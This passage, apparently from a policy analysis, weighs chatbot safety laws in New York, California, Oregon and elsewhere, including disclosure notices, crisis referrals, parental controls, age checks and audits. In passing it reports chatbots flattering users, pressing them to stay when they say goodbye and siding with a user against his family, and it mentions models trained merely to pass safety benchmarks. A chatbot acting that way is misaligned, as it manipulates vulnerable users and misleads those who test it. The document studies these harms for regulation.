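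A third option is to base the duty on how people use a product. If a company's own data showed that many people relied on its chatbot for emotional support, the company would have to test the chatbot in long conversations about personal matters and limit features that deepen dependence, for users of any age. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published estimates of such use. The law would also have to require companies to measure it, because otherwise they could avoid the duty by not collecting the data.

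China's draft is the only rule in the table that addresses Daniel's dependence directly, but to find out that he is becoming dependent, a company has to analyse his private conversations for signs of distress. Limits on the product would protect him without anyone having to judge his mental state. For example, a rule could bar the chatbot from acting hurt when he says goodbye or agreeing that his sister is against him.

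### What is known about the safeguards

Lawmakers have required these safeguards mostly because they seem sensible. The evidence behind them is thin, and much of it comes from studies done for other purposes.

The evidence that reminding users they are talking to an AI helps them is weak. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked just as well on people who knew it came from an AI, and Google says that Gemini told Jonathan Gavalas it was an AI. Neither case tests a notice that reappears every three hours, which might help by interrupting the conversation even if the information itself does little. If knowing that a lifelike conversation partner is a machine feeds delusions, as Østergaard suggested, repeated notices could harm a few people.

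Crisis referrals are useful because a person who wants help can use the number immediately. But OpenAI counted more than 100 of them in Adam Raine's conversations. Oregon's law reasonably requires further intervention when referrals fail, but it doesn't define that intervention. Virginia considered a bill that would have required companies to try to alert emergency services or the police in some high-risk situations. Those alerts might save lives, but false alarms might also send armed officers to people's homes, for example when a user was writing a novel.

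Parental controls depend on parents, whose efforts can fail. Sewell Setzer's parents confiscated his phone, but he found it five days later. California's version is stronger in one respect, because the limits are on by default and parents don't have to find the settings and turn them on. At least at OpenAI, versions for teenagers score better on tests than before. Snapchat's My AI limits some features for young users, but DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC still had concerns about it. Nobody has shown that a chatbot version for teenagers reduces self-harm.

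Rules on particular replies have somewhat better support. Experiments have shown that chatbots influence people by flattering them and by pressing them to stay when they say goodbye. These behaviors vary widely between products, which suggests that companies can reduce them. The British trial found little effect of memory, which makes the ban on it harder to justify. But the trial used brief chats with adults, which are weak evidence of how memory affects a 14-year-old who talks to one character all evening.

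A legislature could give companies some flexibility about which safeguard to use if they agreed to test it in a randomised trial.

### Objections and replies

Some people have nobody else to talk to. Some users credit chatbots with keeping them alive, and losing a companion chatbot can be distressing. These are good arguments against abrupt bans, and for notice periods and help with the transition. They are weaker arguments against a rule on guilt-tripping, because a chatbot can comfort someone without making them feel guilty for leaving.

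The choice is harder for a lonely teenager in New York, where a chatbot is no longer allowed to imply a personal relationship with a minor. Governor Kathy Hochul considers this a benefit and said the law would end minors' access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. She may be right for most children, but no trial has compared teenagers who lose a chatbot companion with those who keep one.

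Age checks affect all users, including adults with good reasons to stay anonymous. If a face-scanning tool wrongly classed 3 percent of adults as minors, 300,000 out of 10 million adult users would have to prove their age another way or accept a child's settings. Identity documents are more accurate but more intrusive, particularly when the company also holds a record of the user's most private thoughts.

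The new laws partly address this. New York requires companies to offer at least one age-check method that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and the company must delete the data immediately after the check. In California, a phone's operating system can pass on a user's age bracket without a birth date, though this won't help someone who uses a web browser. Applying the basic protections at every age would reduce the need for age checks.

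A court challenge would most likely be based on free speech. New York's ban on "personal opinions" looks vulnerable because it depends on what the chatbot expresses, and courts have not settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. Limits on session length, notifications and data use raise fewer difficulties. The California, Washington and New York laws have clauses that preserve the rest of the law if a judge strikes down one part, but Oregon's law has no such clause.

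Vague wording causes problems well before any trial. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) called for testable requirements based on specific product features. The foundation generally opposes regulation, but it has a point here. An engineer can implement "no notifications by default" in an afternoon, while "excessive praise" needs a definition, examples and raters who agree on how to apply them.

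A company that can't tell what the law prohibits may refuse more than it needs to. The safest way to comply with Connecticut's ban on chatbots "capable of" harmful interactions is to exclude minors. California also gives companies a reason to exclude them, because doing so avoids nearly all of the new duties. Some excluded children will lie about their age or move to an app that ignores the law.

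Safety measures can also make people hide what they are thinking, as one person did in the interviews that Kahlon and colleagues describe. California allows a company to respond to an imminent threat by notifying a linked parent if this wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm, but a teenager who knows this may say nothing. The law lets companies offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead, which seems the better default for a child who is afraid of how a parent will react.

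In analysing a related bill, California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff recorded American Innovators Network's complaint that it would burden start-ups disproportionately and the Children's Advocacy Institute's complaint that it did too little for children. Both could be true of a law that requires a lot of paperwork. An audit costs a small company a larger share of its budget. It also examines "internal controls, processes, and systems", so a company could pass without showing that any child was better off.

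California has tried to guard against this. A company that tests its chatbot only on public benchmarks has to justify doing so, which should make it harder to train a model just to pass the tests. A company that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Auditors certify their results under penalty of perjury. But their reports stay confidential when the attorney general obtains them, and the public gets only a yearly summary, starting in 2028. Publishing each product's failure rates in long conversations would let parents and researchers compare products.
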